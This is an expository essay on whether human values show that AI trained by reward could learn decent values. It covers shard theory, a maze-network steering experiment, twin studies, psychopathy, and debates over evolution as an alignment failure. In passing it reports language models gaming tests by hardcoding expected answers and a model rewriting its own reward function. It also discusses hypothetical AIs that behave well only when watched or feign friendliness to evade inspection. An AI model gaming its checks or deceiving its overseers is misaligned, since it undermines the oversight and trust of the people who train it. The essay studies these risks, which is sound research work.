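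In the test, the cheese could be anywhere, and the network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner instead. Mini and colleagues examined about 5,000 mazes in which the paths to the cheese and the corner forked. Always guessing that the network would reach the cheese would have been right 71.4% of the time, while a simple statistical model that used only three distances was right 82.4% of the time. The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese mattered even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps along the path, which suggests that the network was more likely to pursue cheese that was nearby in the image.

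The researchers then looked at a layer about halfway through the network, where the activity forms 128 grids of numbers, each roughly a map of the maze. In 11 of these grids, high numbers marked the position of the cheese. When the researchers replaced the 11 grids with those from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere, the network's preferred move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When the replacements came from a different maze with the cheese in the same place, the move changed in only 11%. Raising just one of the layer's 32,768 numbers was often enough to draw the network to another part of the maze.

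The researchers could also adjust the two influences separately. Subtracting the activity pattern that the cheese produced made the network less likely to go to the cheese, and adding a different pattern made it more likely to go to the corner. Doing both at once had both effects. But adding the cheese pattern did not make the network more likely to go to the cheese.

This was good early evidence that one kind of reward can produce more than one goal, and that the situation helps determine which goal prevails. It is much weaker evidence about human values, because the cheese and the corner were two clues to the same reward and training had rarely given the network a reason to choose between them, whereas a person's love of a friend and desire for money often conflict. The researchers also picked this network because they knew it sometimes pursued the wrong goal, and predictions based on their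 three distances were still wrong for more than one choice in six.

In 2022, Turner argued that a system was unlikely to start out with thoughts about reward, so training would have none to strengthen. Turner withdrew this argument for language models in 2025 because they learn from huge amounts of human writing before reinforcement begins. From that writing, they have already learned the concept of reward and read that intelligent machines want it. Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce it spontaneously. The original argument still works for children, who make friends years before they learn about dopamine's role in reward.

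Language models in 2025 often exploited flaws in their tasks, for example by writing the expected answers to a software test directly into a program. Turner points out that this does not require any interest in the reward signal. In an earlier experiment, Anthropic gradually led Claude toward rewriting its own reward function, but the model did so in far fewer than 1% of about 33,000 trials.

These results are evidence against a general desire for reward, but they do not show that language models have separate motives for separate contexts, because different motives can produce the same behaviour. When a model writes "to get higher reward", it may be repeating a familiar phrase or using "reward" to mean doing well. Turner's disappointing result with steering vectors in Gemini 1.5 is more directly relevant to whether models have separate motives.

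### What would count against the theory

Shard theory is hard to refute by pointing to what particular people value, because it allows different histories of reward to produce a very wide range of values. When a reader asked for falsifiable predictions, the reply was that the theory's assumptions are the best place to attack. If the brain did not learn by reinforcement, the theory would fail. If evolution had built specialized mental modules for most of what people care about, shards would explain only a small part of human values.

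Turner argues that the theory still limits what we should expect. In well-known experiments on obedience, people followed cruel orders from a man in a lab coat. Turner's explanation is that they had often been rewarded for deferring to such figures in similar situations. Evidence that ordinary people become especially obedient around chihuahuas would count against the theory. But this test is easy to pass, since almost any account of human learning makes the same prediction.

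*Shard Theory: Is It True for Humans* argues that a dog with human experiences would still develop different values, so brain structure must matter more than shard theory allows. In the discussion of the essay, a reader replied that shard theory expects this result, because a dog's brain supplies different rewards and has different abilities. The reader said the theory predicts that brain structure makes little further difference once rewards and abilities are the same. If so, deafness should affect a person's values in the same way whether its cause lies in the ear or in the brain. Researchers could check this, but nobody in the discussion offered data.

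Testing the theory more directly would require a way to identify shards. A sympathetic critic noted in December 2022 that the theory had no precise definition of a shard and no procedure for finding one in an agent. The maze experiment partly addresses this problem for one small network, but nobody has done the same for a human value such as love for a friend.

Other critics point to evidence that values are partly heritable. Pope replies that genes can influence values through the reward circuits. For example, someone whose circuits respond strongly to sugar will probably learn to like sweets. This reply answers the objection but makes the theory harder to test, because inherited differences in values no longer count against it.

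## How much of human decency is learned and how much is inborn

Pope's reply allows that genes influence values a good deal, so testing premise 1 takes more than checking whether values run in families. If genes supply only simple rewards and experience turns these into kindness, people are good examples of minds with learned values, but if genes supply kindness more or less directly, people are a much less useful example for anyone hoping to train kindness.

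### What genes can build into a brain

Turner argued in July 2022 that genes cannot attach a desire directly to a learned concept, such as a juice pouch. Suppose programmers want an AI to value trees. They can't write code in advance that counts the trees the AI thinks there are, because they don't know where in the network its concept of a tree will form. Turner thinks the same obstacle applies to genes with the fear of death, and with thoughts about one's family, cheating on a partner or who has higher status. Inborn circuits can still respond to raw sensation, such as the sight of a cute face, because the nerves from the eye arrive in predictable places.

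Turner considers the objection that concepts might still form in predictable places relative to one another, such as the concept of a person near those of shapes. He answers that people blind from birth organize much of the cortex differently. If concern for others depended on a circuit that located the concept of a person by its usual place, blind people should lack that concern, but they don't.

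One reader proposed that genes could get around the obstacle by holding the equivalent of a few pictures of trees and, once the brain had developed, attaching a feeling to whichever cells responded most strongly to them. The inborn face and voice detectors in Byrnes's account of friendship play a similar role. Turner's argument therefore shows at most that genes must reach learned concepts indirectly.

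Turner has also become less confident that genes can't access several interesting kinds of thought. In 2022, Turner's estimates of the chance that they can ranged from 3% to 8%, depending on the kind. In October 2024, Turner raised the estimate to 30% because researchers had developed gradient routing, a training technique that confines some of what a network learns to a chosen region. If genes do something similar in the cortex, they could attach feelings to a region without finding individual concepts.

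Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, objected in October 2022 that Turner's argument rules out too much, since genes reliably build hearts and spines without any access to how the finished organs work. Defenders of shard theory replied that Miller was explaining how evolution selects a trait, while Turner was asking how a brain develops it. Babies blink from birth, but nobody is born fearing death as an idea or wanting dollar bills. Miller was not persuaded, because nobody can trace every step from genes to a finger either.

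Miller is right that evolution can reliably produce a fear of death, but a trait that develops reliably may still depend on learning. As he notes, genes don't have to encode anything that a child's surroundings always provide, such as gravity and solid objects. Other people are almost always present too. If decency needs both inborn rewards and years of care from adults, it would appear in almost every society and look inborn, even though a child raised without that care might never develop it.

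### Twin studies of values

Miller's main evidence comes from behaviour genetics, the study of how genes contribute to differences in behaviour. He cites a 2015 analysis of 2,748 papers, covering 17,804 traits and more than 14 million pairs of twins, which found an average heritability of 0.49. Political values and the main personality traits are each about 40% heritable. Miller also lists studies that found genetic influence on empathy, moral intuitions, religious belief and violent crime. Growing up in the same home usually made little difference. He concludes that shard theory comes too close to treating the mind as a blank slate.

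*Heritability* is the share of the differences among people in a population that genetic differences account for. If *V*<sub>P</sub> is the total variance of a trait and *V*<sub>G</sub> the part that comes from genes, then

*h*² = *V*<sub>G</sub> / *V*<sub>P</sub>

Twins give a rough way to estimate it. Identical twins share all their genes and fraternal twins share about half of those that vary, but both kinds usually share a home. If *r*<sub>I</sub> is the correlation between identical twins and *r*<sub>F</sub> the correlation between fraternal twins, then

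*h*² ≈ 2(*r*<sub>I</sub> − *r*<sub>F</sub>)

Suppose researchers score twins on generosity and find correlations of 0.5 for identical pairs (*r*<sub>I</sub>) and 0.25 for fraternal pairs (*r*<sub>F</sub>). The estimated heritability is 0.5. The estimated contribution of the shared home is 2*r*<sub>F</sub> − *r*<sub>I</sub>, which here is zero.

These figures don't show that half of anyone's generosity is inborn. Playing basketball is probably heritable because height is, even though genes don't contain the rules of the game. Turner makes the same point about mathematics, since evolution is very unlikely to have produced a special ability for it. Genes might likewise affect generosity by making other people's smiles more or less rewarding, in which case people would still learn generosity through reinforcement. Pope had expected genes to explain about half of the variation in a typical trait,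 including values, and thinks shard theory rules out only extreme genetic determinism.

Twin studies also can't explain what people have in common. Genes build hands with five fingers, but the number of fingers has low heritability because most of the differences come from accidents. If nearly everyone feels some concern for a crying child, a study of differences between people can't show where that concern came from. It also can't detect the effect of a culture in which all the twins grew up. A whole society could come to abhor slavery without any change in the heritability of its members' attitudes.

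Miller also points out that heritability often rises as people grow up, whereas he would expect it to fall if genes only set up a few rewards before birth and experience did the rest. The heritability of intelligence goes from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood, and one study found that the heritability of children's helpfulness rose between the ages of two and seven. Byrnes, who finds twin studies convincing, thinks learning from inborn rewards should produce this rise. For example, a girl might have reward circuits that would make authoritarian ideas appealing to her, but if she has a sheltered childhood and never hears any, she can't adopt them until she has met more people and read more books. Reward circuits also change with age, most obviously at puberty.

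The twin evidence is therefore compatible with premise 1, but it is less encouraging about what upbringing can achieve. Parents praise and punish their children for years, hoping to make them kind, yet the home they provide seems to explain few of the differences between adults. AI developers have more control than parents, as Byrnes points out, because they can write the reward function, the rule that determines when the learner gets reward. A mother can praise her son for sharing, but she can't decide how rewarding he finds her praise.

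### People with little concern for others

Some people grow up with little concern for anyone else. Psychologists call this psychopathy when it involves a lasting lack of guilt and empathy, often with deceit and impulsiveness. Writers on alignment more often say "sociopath". Byrnes uses a figure of about 1% of the population. A commenter on one of his essays estimated about 10%, but added that the trait lies on a spectrum and that most of those people are not especially ruthless. Twin studies typically find that genes account for around half of the variation in psychopathic traits.

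Even so, genes do not fully determine who becomes a psychopath. Suppose psychopaths are the 1% of people beyond a cutoff on a normally distributed scale, and that genes account for half of the variation on that scale and the shared home for none. The identical twin of a psychopath would then have about a 13% chance of being one too. That is thirteen times the usual risk, but most such twins would not be psychopaths.

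Psychopathy is a hard case for the argument from humans because some psychopaths have fairly ordinary childhoods. They have parents, friends and teachers who praise and punish them, and their brains learn from reward. They also come to value things, often money, excitement or control. Premise 1 can therefore be true of psychopaths, so learning from reward in a human family does not guarantee decency.

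Byrnes thinks psychopaths lack a particular kind of reward. According to *Social drives 1*, the brain reacts to another person with a burst of bodily arousal, and the strength of this burst multiplies the sympathy that follows. Someone whose arousal is low from birth would see the same tears as everyone else but feel little when the crying stops. Other explanations fit the evidence too, such as a weak response to threats or a habit of attention that screens out distress. Psychopathy is good evidence that ordinary experience is not enough to produce decency, but much weaker evidence about what else is needed.

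### Byrnes on ruthlessness and social instincts

Byrnes (2026) argues in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* that a machine that learned and planned from reward would by default turn out like a psychopath. ASI, or artificial superintelligence, is AI far more capable than people. Byrnes presents the argument as a dialogue with an imaginary optimist, who objects that ruthlessness is a strange and specific thing to expect from a mind picked at random. Byrnes agrees, but replies that nobody gets a capable mind by picking at random. If an AI can run a company for years or invent a new science, something must explain how it finds actions that work.

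Byrnes knows of only two adequate explanations. An AI may imitate skilled people, or it may use what he calls consequentialism, which means pursuing certain outcomes by searching for actions that bring them about. Reinforcement learning and planning algorithms do the latter, and they use any means that works. Such a system might start from the idea that it is good for a person to be happy and conclude that it should drug him by force. In the same way, "it's bad to lie" can become "it's bad to get caught lying". Byrnes says that people who built such systems before language models took over know this from experience, and one example is the boat that kept circling to hit the same green blocks. But those systems were simple and had no concept of a person to care about, so while they show that reward can produce ruthless behaviour, they don't show whether a richer learner would end up the same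 way.

Humans also plan and learn from reward, so Byrnes has to explain why most of them are not ruthless. He finds both shard theory's explanation and the idea that people aren't clever enough unsatisfying. He thinks evolution added social instincts to the human reward function, and he considers two of their effects especially important.

Sympathy Reward makes it pleasant to see a friend happy and unpleasant to see her suffer. It depends on an inborn setting that marks people as friends or enemies, and when the setting changes to "enemy", the other person's suffering becomes pleasant. The same circuit would produce both compassion and spite, so even an inborn basis for decency would not make people decent toward everyone.

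Approval Reward matters more to Byrnes's argument. Byrnes (2025), in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, explains it with a woman called Zoe. When Zoe pays attention to someone and seems pleased, that person feels good, so he comes to want Zoe to like him and what he does. He then feels the same reward when he only imagines what Zoe would think. Byrnes suspects that this happens thousands of times a day for most people. It would explain why an 18-year-old who plans to become a doctor studies chemistry many years before her career begins, because she already feels proud of being the sort of person who does.

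Byrnes contrasts the human reward system with that of a robot whose owner secretly presses a reward button whenever he sees it following a rule. Byrnes expects the robot to learn to want to be seen following rules, and to break them when nobody is looking. The human reward system can respond to a person's own thoughts and plans, so a dishonest plan can feel shameful before anyone else could know about it. On this account, people also come to want the desires that their friends and heroes would admire. An ordinary reinforcement learner has no such source of desires about its own desires. If it wants something, it will normally want to keep wanting it, because that helps it get the thing.

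Some independent evidence suggests that evolution shaped these feelings. Sznycer (2019), in *Forms and Functions of the Self-Conscious Emotions*, reviews evidence that natural selection produced pride, shame and guilt to manage how people value one another. Pride encourages achievements that others will value, shame limits the damage when others learn something discreditable about a person, and guilt leads people to make amends to someone whose welfare they neglected. But this would not confirm the particular circuit Byrnes proposes.

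Beren Millidge thinks evolution may not have needed to add empathy. He argued in 2023 that the brain learns to predict which situations are rewarding, and that these predictions naturally carry over from one's own pain to similar-looking pain in others. Byrnes, in *Against empathy-by-default*, answers that brains easily learn to feel differently about things that have something in common, as people do about tofu and feta. Seeing someone else burn a hand doesn't hurt the observer, so an early tendency to flinch should fade unless a separate reward signal maintains it. Psychopathy is evidence for Byrnes's view, since psychopaths lack empathy despite ample opportunity to notice that other people's pain resembles their own. But if the condition also weakens feelings about one's own pain or fear, there would be less to carry over, and Millidge could still be right.

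### Whether culture does the work

Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI and economics, attributes most human decency to culture. In an exchange with Byrnes, he argued that inborn human motives are mostly basic and physical, such as preferring a room at 20 degrees Celsius to one at 10. People adopted property rights and contracts because these helped them cooperate, and only later came to feel that they ought to respect them. On his view, people seldom plan elaborate deceptions because deception seldom benefits them. When it does, it spreads, and he cites students who cheat with ChatGPT. Schools then have to change the rules so that students are again better off being honest.

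Barnett concludes that if good behaviour is a solution to the problem of living with others, a rational AI in a similar position should adopt it too. Even an AI that wanted only paperclips, if it were about as capable as a person, would do better to buy and make them legally than to steal them and risk being shut down.

Byrnes doubts that people behave well because they have done this calculation. Most would spend months learning a profession but have never spent even an afternoon working out how to get away with theft. They don't consider it because they want to do what looks right to people they respect. Byrnes also knows a scientist he regards as a sociopath, who took undue credit for a major project and recruited students with insecure visas because they couldn't quit. The man became head of research at a large university. His career is a counterexample to the idea that institutions reliably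 punish ruthlessness, though one case isn't enough to tell how often ruthlessness succeeds.

Byrnes argues that norms are stable because about 99% of people care about them for their own sake and will shame or punish the rest, even when doing so hurts them. If the proportions were reversed, the police, judges and tax inspectors would mostly be looking for ways to cheat too, and Barnett's institutions would have almost no one inclined to defend them. Enforcement itself therefore relies on people who aren't acting only out of self-interest, though this doesn't settle whether human restraint survives when enforcement disappears.

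Scholars of norms have a similar disagreement. *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* describes psychological mechanisms dedicated to learning local rules, following them and punishing people who break them. Heyes, in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, disputes that people inherit such mechanisms genetically and argues that cultural evolution explains the evidence better.

Culture and inborn rewards may well play different roles. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues that approval and disapproval have passed on norms since early in human history by reinforcing and punishing behaviour. Approval can reinforce behaviour only if people find it rewarding, as Byrnes supposes. But a desire for approval does not determine what people will approve of. The same boy may grow up proud of being merciful if his heroes admire mercy, or proud of his raids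 if the people around him admire raiding. Byrnes's theory explains why people absorb norms so readily, but the content of those norms has to come largely from elsewhere, so a good part of Barnett's case remains.

### What premise 5 requires

If Byrnes is right, the "similar methods" in premise 5 must include similar rewards. A company that rewards an AI for finished tasks would copy how people learn but leave out the rewards of sympathy and approval. The human case would then show that a learner with those rewards can become decent, but it would give no reason to expect reinforcement alone to produce decency.

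Developers could try to add the missing rewards, but Byrnes, who works on this problem, says nobody yet knows how to write something like Approval Reward into a program, or exactly how it works in people. Even a perfect copy might not be enough, because he can't rule out that a kind person can develop only in a human body, among other people and at human speed. He therefore calls the human example "highly suggestive but not an airtight proof" that a solution exists for AI.

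One commenter on the February dialogue thought the particular reward might not matter. The commenter argued that people evolved among others who were good at spotting false friends, so the easiest way to seem trustworthy was to be trustworthy. Developers who inspect an AI's behaviour and inner workings could put similar pressure on it. Byrnes replied that a clever mind can keep up a pretence without much difficulty, since people routinely talk about a television character and the actor in the same sentence. He also noted that programmers normally write the reward function themselves, so no process like evolution selects it. The commenter's proposal depends on developers being better at spotting deception than the AI is at hiding it, and this becomes harder to achieve as the AI becomes more capable.

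Language models may acquire human restraint by a different route. Byrnes accepts that imitating human writing makes them less ruthless, because most of the people who wrote it are not ruthless. He expects the effect to wear off if they go far beyond what people have written. He imagines sealing millions of them in a box for thousands of years and opening it to find entirely new sciences. To develop those sciences, the models would need some way to choose which new ideas to keep, and Byrnes believes they would have to choose by whether the ideas worked. As they trained on more of their own discoveries, the human writing would influence them less.

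Other commenters thought the original character didn't have to fade. Developers could keep training it alongside everything else, and a system that already had decent values might use them to judge what to learn next, as people do. One thought this was more likely than not to work, at least for AI of roughly human ability. Neither side had an experiment long enough to settle the question.

If imitation works, it makes AI safer but doesn't support premise 5. A child becomes kind by living among people and responding to inborn rewards, whereas a language model would have copied kindness from the writing of people who grew up that way. Most of those writers had only ordinary power over others, so the model would have few examples of how a decent person behaves without the usual checks on power.

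## Whether humans are a failure of alignment to evolution

Yudkowsky and others use the human case as a warning, with natural selection as the trainer. For hundreds of thousands of years it favoured whatever genes left the most copies, and it produced a species that loves music and sweet food and uses contraception. They argue that if so much selection did not make people want to spread their genes, training an AI to promote human welfare may not give it that goal.

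*Inclusive genetic fitness* is success in passing on one's genes, counting the copies that relatives carry. It has a direct part, which comes from an individual's own offspring, and an indirect part, which comes from the extra offspring that relatives have because of the individual's help. A standard rule in biology gives the condition under which a gene for helping relatives will spread:

*rb* > *c*

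Here *c* is the number of offspring the helper gives up, *b* is the number the relative gains, and *r* is how closely the two are related (1/2 for full sisters). A woman who has one fewer child so that her sister can raise three more increases her inclusive fitness, since 1/2 × 3 = 1.5 is greater than 1, though hardly anyone makes this calculation before helping a sister.

### The warning

Yudkowsky made the argument in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal. He wrote that training a system very hard on an exact, simple target does not give the system an internal copy of that target to pursue in new surroundings. His example is humans, who kept behaving much as natural selection favoured even after farming began. Then a burst of technology, including contraception, arrived too fast for selection to respond.

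Yudkowsky also thinks that abilities survive such a change better than goals do. Someone with a false belief makes bad predictions and so discovers the error. Nothing similar corrects a goal that matches the intended one in familiar situations but departs from it elsewhere. Nate Soares, also of MIRI, calls the feared result a *sharp left turn*, in which an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new fields but its good behaviour does not.

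Soares (2022), in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, proposes some tests of whether people want fitness. Suppose someone offered to replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a calculating module that was better at finding safe places to live, or to kill you and use your atoms to build something that spread your genes as efficiently as possible. A mind that cared only about fitness would accept both offers. Most parents would also go on loving their children if the children moved to silicon and no longer had genes. In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky wrote that minds devoted to fitness would have no interest in sex with birth control and would give up sweets as soon as sweets became bad for survival or reproduction.

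Yudkowsky and Soares brought the argument to a wider public in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* describes the relevant chapter, "You Don't Get What You Train For", as a cautionary tale for anyone who expects to get friendly AIs by selecting ones that seem friendly. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares used food as an example. A taste for sugar and fat led our ancestors to eat well, but once people could make Oreos and Doritos, a small gap between what they pursued and what was good for them grew large.

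Yudkowsky's favourite example is ice cream. People evolved to want foods like honey and cooked gazelle, but ice cream suits their taste buds better than anything that existed then. In the book, an alien who knew how human taste evolved would expect people to crave bear fat with honey and salt flakes. One reader made the dish and found it surprisingly good, so the alien's guess was reasonable, but it would not have led anyone to predict ice cream. Sucralose would have been even harder to predict, because a taste for sweetness had been useful as a way to get energy, and sucralose tastes sweet but provides almost none.

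### Pope's reply

Pope argued in March 2023 that human evolution is almost no guide to how hard AI alignment will be. Selection acts on genes, and according to shard theory, genes influence values only indirectly, through reward circuits and how the brain learns.

Nobody can value fitness without a concept of it, and our ancestors had none, so no change in their reward circuits could have made them care about it. Selection therefore had no concern for fitness to favour, and instead favoured circuits that made people care about things they could recognize, such as food and children. Pope thinks it would be an enormous coincidence if those circuits also made modern people care about fitness once biologists had described it. He compares this to trying to get a plane to a particular airport by choosing only the shape of its fuselage before takeoff, without knowing where the airport is.

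He argues that AI developers are in a better position. Gradient descent, the usual method of training a network, directly adjusts the connection strengths that hold whatever values the network has. An AI will also probably have a concept of human values before its training ends.

Pope compares genes to the code that runs a training process, and the connections in a person's brain to the connection strengths in a trained network. On this view, a child born in a modern city is a new learner, not a system that was trained on the savanna and now faces unfamiliar conditions. She has never learned to hunt gazelle, and because her experiences differ from those of her ancestors, we should expect her to want different things.

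He explains the taste for ice cream in seven steps:

1. Ancestors who ate more sugar, fat and salt tended to have more children.
2. Selection therefore favoured reward circuits that led people to look for such food.
3. People today have circuits that respond to sugar, fat and salt, to a degree that depends on things like hunger and mood.
4. When they eat these things now, they get reward.
5. Having eaten such food, they become more inclined to eat it again.
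6. Someone who discovers a good source of it gets into the habit of going back, and we call this a food preference.
7. Sellers can make money from food that creates strong preferences, so they develop products like ice cream.

A person who eats ice cream gets reward and wants more of it, as expected, so the desire for ice cream is not a failure to generalize. Pope concluded that the lesson for AI is to avoid rewarding it for bad actions. He acknowledged that this is not easy, because developers often use a learned reward function whose details they don't know.

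### What commenters answered

One reader asked whether this meant that developers should use the true reward function. Pope replied that he was not proposing a method, only arguing that ice cream illustrates the wrong danger. In the frightening stories about AI, he said, a system behaves well throughout training and badly afterwards, whereas people come to love ice cream because eating it was rewarding. The reader accepted this but still expected developers to reward things they would regret, because they would use a simple reward where they needed a correct one.

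Another commenter's objection is harder to dismiss. If an AI keeps learning after deployment, its developers no longer choose each reward. They have chosen only the mechanism that assigns rewards, which is also all that natural selection could shape in humans. The AI could then find its own equivalent of ice cream years after anyone had checked what its reward function responded to. Pope's answer works much better for systems that learn only under supervision.

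The reader who had asked about the true reward function also disputed which parts of the two stories correspond, suggesting that a language model's long training is like evolution and its reading of a single prompt is like a lifetime, since models can learn new tasks from the prompt. If that is right, the comparison with evolution applies again. It seems less apt for values than for skills, because a language model's main training already gives it concepts such as kindness and honesty, while genes do not give a newborn such concepts.

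Pope's own comparison, from reward to values within one life, also contains a mismatch. Another critic of Yudkowsky pointed out that human values are themselves a failure to adopt the goal of the human reward system, and that this has happened billions of times. This is reassuring to anyone who fears a mind obsessed with its own reward signal, but it also means that a designer has to predict which values a given reward will produce. A desire for ice cream is easy to predict, since people come to want roughly the thing that gave them reward, but a concern for strangers would have been harder to predict from the reward circuits.

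Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), rejected human evolution as evidence about sudden jumps in AI ability. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objected that explaining one episode in human history is no reason to stop citing evolution altogether, and that the same standard would rule out most arguments from past cases. One reply in the discussion was that evolution and AI training share some causes, but these play different roles in the two processes, so someone could expect AI training to produce no alignment problems and still predict everything that happened to humans. *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* called Pope's account of evolutionary history misleading, in particular his claim that almost everything an animal learns is lost when its generation dies.

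The point about shared causes is sound when applied to forecasts. But one case is enough to refute a universal claim, and the human case refutes the claim that a mind will always want what the process that produced it selected for.

### Whether selection has a goal at all

Kaj Sotala's *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (2023) disputes the premise that evolution optimized humans for fitness. It argues that selection favours particular traits, which keep changing, and that fitness only measures how strongly selection favours each one.

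Sotala illustrates this with a breeder who likes pale moths. She has 100 moths and one gene for colour, which comes in a light form and a dark form. Of the moths, 36 have two light copies, 48 have one of each and 16 have two dark copies. She lets all of the first group breed, three quarters of the second and half of the third. If each breeding moth contributes 100 sperm or eggs, the numbers are:

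light: (36 × 100) + (36 × 50) = 5,400 copies, up from 120

dark: (36 × 50) + (8 × 100) = 2,600 copies, up from 80

The fitness of the light form is 5,400/120 = 45 and that of the dark form is 2,600/80 = 32.5. The light form's share rises from 60% to 67.5%. The breeder wanted pale moths, and the fitness figures measure how much she favoured them, so it would be odd to say that she was trying to produce fit ones. *Concepts of fitness and selection* supports this reading. It argues that fitness measures the intensity of selection under each of four definitions, including inclusive fitness, and that this is why biologists can state the basic theory without the word "fitness".

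Natural selection can even reverse which trait it favours. When factories blackened English cities, dark moths became more common because birds had trouble seeing them, and when the air cleared, pale ones returned. Some bacteria gain by producing a poison along with its antidote, until all their neighbours are immune. Making the poison then wastes energy, and once the poison is gone, so does making the antidote. When both have disappeared, producing them is an advantage again.

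Sotala adds that people still want most of what selection made them want. In a 2022 study, 78% of respondents had children or wanted them. People have also long limited their families. Among the Ache, foragers in Paraguay, parents killed or abandoned about a fifth of their children. They were always on the move and had to guard small children constantly in a dangerous jungle. Researchers who lived with the Ayoreo of Bolivia recorded 54 infanticides in 141 births. The Ayoreo often buried babies born of brief affairs that women had before settling into a stable relationship. Contraception gave people a far less terrible way to limit their families, which Sotala thinks they had always done by weighing children against everything else they cared about.

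A commenter called leogao agreed with most of the biology but not with Sotala's conclusion. A breeder chooses a colour and then arranges for animals of that colour to survive, but in a sooty city dark moths become common *because* they survive and reproduce. Leogao therefore argued that survival and reproduction describe what nature selects for better than any colour does. The Go-playing program AlphaGo also had to change its tactics as its opponents improved, but its training rewarded winning throughout. Sotala answered that training shaped AlphaGo toward winning from the start, whereas humans got a mixture of desires, some closely connected with having children and others, like the urge to make art, only loosely.

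Leogao also doubted that old desires guarantee familiar behaviour. Curiosity, altruism and the fear of death are ancient, but for nearly all of history they led nobody to eradicate a disease, until people eradicated smallpox. Sotala thought someone from the distant past would have understood why people eradicated it, and might have cheered. If an AI's values carried over to new conditions as human values did, we would probably be pleased with the result.

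In this exchange, Sotala distinguished a weak version of the warning from a strong one. The weak version, which Sotala accepts, holds that a drive keeps working as before even when it no longer has the effects that made it useful. The strong version holds that behaviour will end up unrecognizably different from what training was meant to produce. The history of human desire is good evidence for the weak version but little evidence for the strong one.

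Evolution cannot want anything and so cannot be disappointed, but this does not answer the warning either. Soares accepts the point and is not reassured by it. An AI might similarly decide that human wishes were too muddled to count as goals, and it might not care about them even if they were clear.

### Success by head count

Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, grants that evolution has an objective and argues that humans achieved it. On a scale where an average great ape species scores 1 for the number of copies of its genes, he puts humans above 10,000. It does not matter that many individuals have no children, because selection works by trying many variants, most of which fail. If intelligence usually turned animals against reproduction, we might expect to find the ruins of intelligent species that died out for lack of interest in having young, but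 he knows of none. He acknowledges that this evidence is biased, since only a species that had avoided this fate could be here to look for such ruins.

Critics replied that selection does not favour large populations. It favours genes that become more common *relative to others* in the same population, and these can be quite different. One of them imagined a gene that helps its carriers a little while harming everyone. To put numbers on it, let *p* be the share of the population with the gene, and suppose that the average number of surviving offspring per parent, where 1 keeps the population steady, is

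1 − 0.2*p* for those without the gene

1.05 × (1 − 0.2*p*) for those with it

Carriers of the gene always do 5% better than their neighbours, so it spreads until everyone has it. By then the average has fallen to 1.05 × 0.8 = 0.84, and the population shrinks by 16% each generation. By the relative measure, people who choose to have fewer children than they could raise, as many in rich societies do, are plainly not pursuing their genes' success.

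Cannell called this a detail, arguing that humans are not a failure by any reasonable measure so far. But the verdict depends heavily on the measure. One of his supporters proposed total body mass, which puts cattle ahead of people. *Evolution's selection target depends on your weighting* argues more broadly that evolution has mostly produced bacteria or trees, depending on how one counts living things.

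Byrnes gave a better reason for doubt in the comments on Cannell's essay. The history of life so far fits a process that favours copies of DNA molecules, but it fits equally well a process that favours copies of the same information in any form, including a computer simulation. If people one day upload their minds and abandon DNA, that will be a total loss by the first description and a triumph by the second, and we can't tell from anything that has happened yet which description is correct. An AI's training record could leave its goal equally ambiguous. When asked, in effect, how likely a trained system is to fail catastrophically at what its trainers rewarded, Byrnes said the answer depended on the learning method, and guessed about 50% for the kind he expects developers to use.

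### A designer who comes back to look

Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training, and replaces it with a story in which a demigod named Ev designs humans 100,000 years ago. Ev wants each human to have high inclusive fitness. She gives them a powerful way of learning and a set of inborn rewards, such as pleasure in sweet food and an aversion to injury. She tests her design in Africa, adjusts it, leaves, and returns in 2025.

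Unlike natural selection, Ev has intentions, and she chose each reward for a good reason. People still surprise her in many ways. They get tattoos and care where Jupiter is in the sky. Some dislike the appetite she gave them and take Ozempic to change it, and others take hormonal birth control. Her reward for exploring new places now keeps people indoors playing video games. People don't want genetic fitness for its own sake, since if they did, men would offer their life savings to donate sperm. When Ev left, she already knew they didn't want it, but this made little difference until they could remake their surroundings.

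Byrnes declines to say whether Ev should be pleased, because she is fictional and many different goals would have led her to the same design. He emphasizes instead that she didn't foresee how it would turn out. AI developers will also choose rewards carefully, and their systems will then invent options that nobody had considered.

Byrnes notices a trend in these surprises. People have made things that trigger their inborn rewards more and more directly, though few set out to do so. So far this has had little effect on friendship and compassion, because technology has not imitated people very well. He worries that artificial companions will change that. If he is right, the values that seem to make people decent could be diverted to artificial substitutes, as the taste for honey was. That would be a problem for premise 3, the claim that learned values stay good as their owner gains power, even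 if those values are entirely decent now.

Ev stayed on Mount Olympus for all 100,000 years, but developers can test an AI before release, look inside it and correct it as it works. Pope and Millidge also argue that good intentions should apply to more situations than skill does. Byrnes, for example, has no idea how to make a super-plague, but he is firmly against making one. An AI that had learned what people want could apply that knowledge to things that no one yet knows how to do. Byrnes takes this argument seriously but remains mostly pessimistic, since an AI that keeps developing new ideas may come to understand the world in terms that its original motives don't fit.

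### Inheriting an objective and having decent values

Yudkowsky and Soares ask whether a mind takes on the objective of the process that made it, while Turner and Pope ask whether a mind that learns from reward can come to have decent values. The same person can meet one of these standards and fail the other. A woman who has no children of her own and adopts two orphans from another country has done almost nothing to spread her genes, but most people would call her kind. A fertility doctor who secretly uses his own sperm on dozens of patients has spread his genes widely and betrayed his patients' trust.

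Humans can therefore be a failure of alignment to evolution and still be an existence proof of decent learned values, at least if human standards are a fair test of decency. The failure is even welcome in one respect, because people who had fully inherited fitness as their goal would treat others more ruthlessly.

A designer ultimately wants an AI with decent values, even if they arise for reasons she never planned. An AI that faithfully adopted a cruel objective would be a disaster. But she has to choose a training method before seeing the result, so she needs to know whether aiming at kindness tends to produce it. She can't learn this from human decency, because nobody aimed at it. Selection for fitness happened to produce creatures with a good deal of kindness and some spite.

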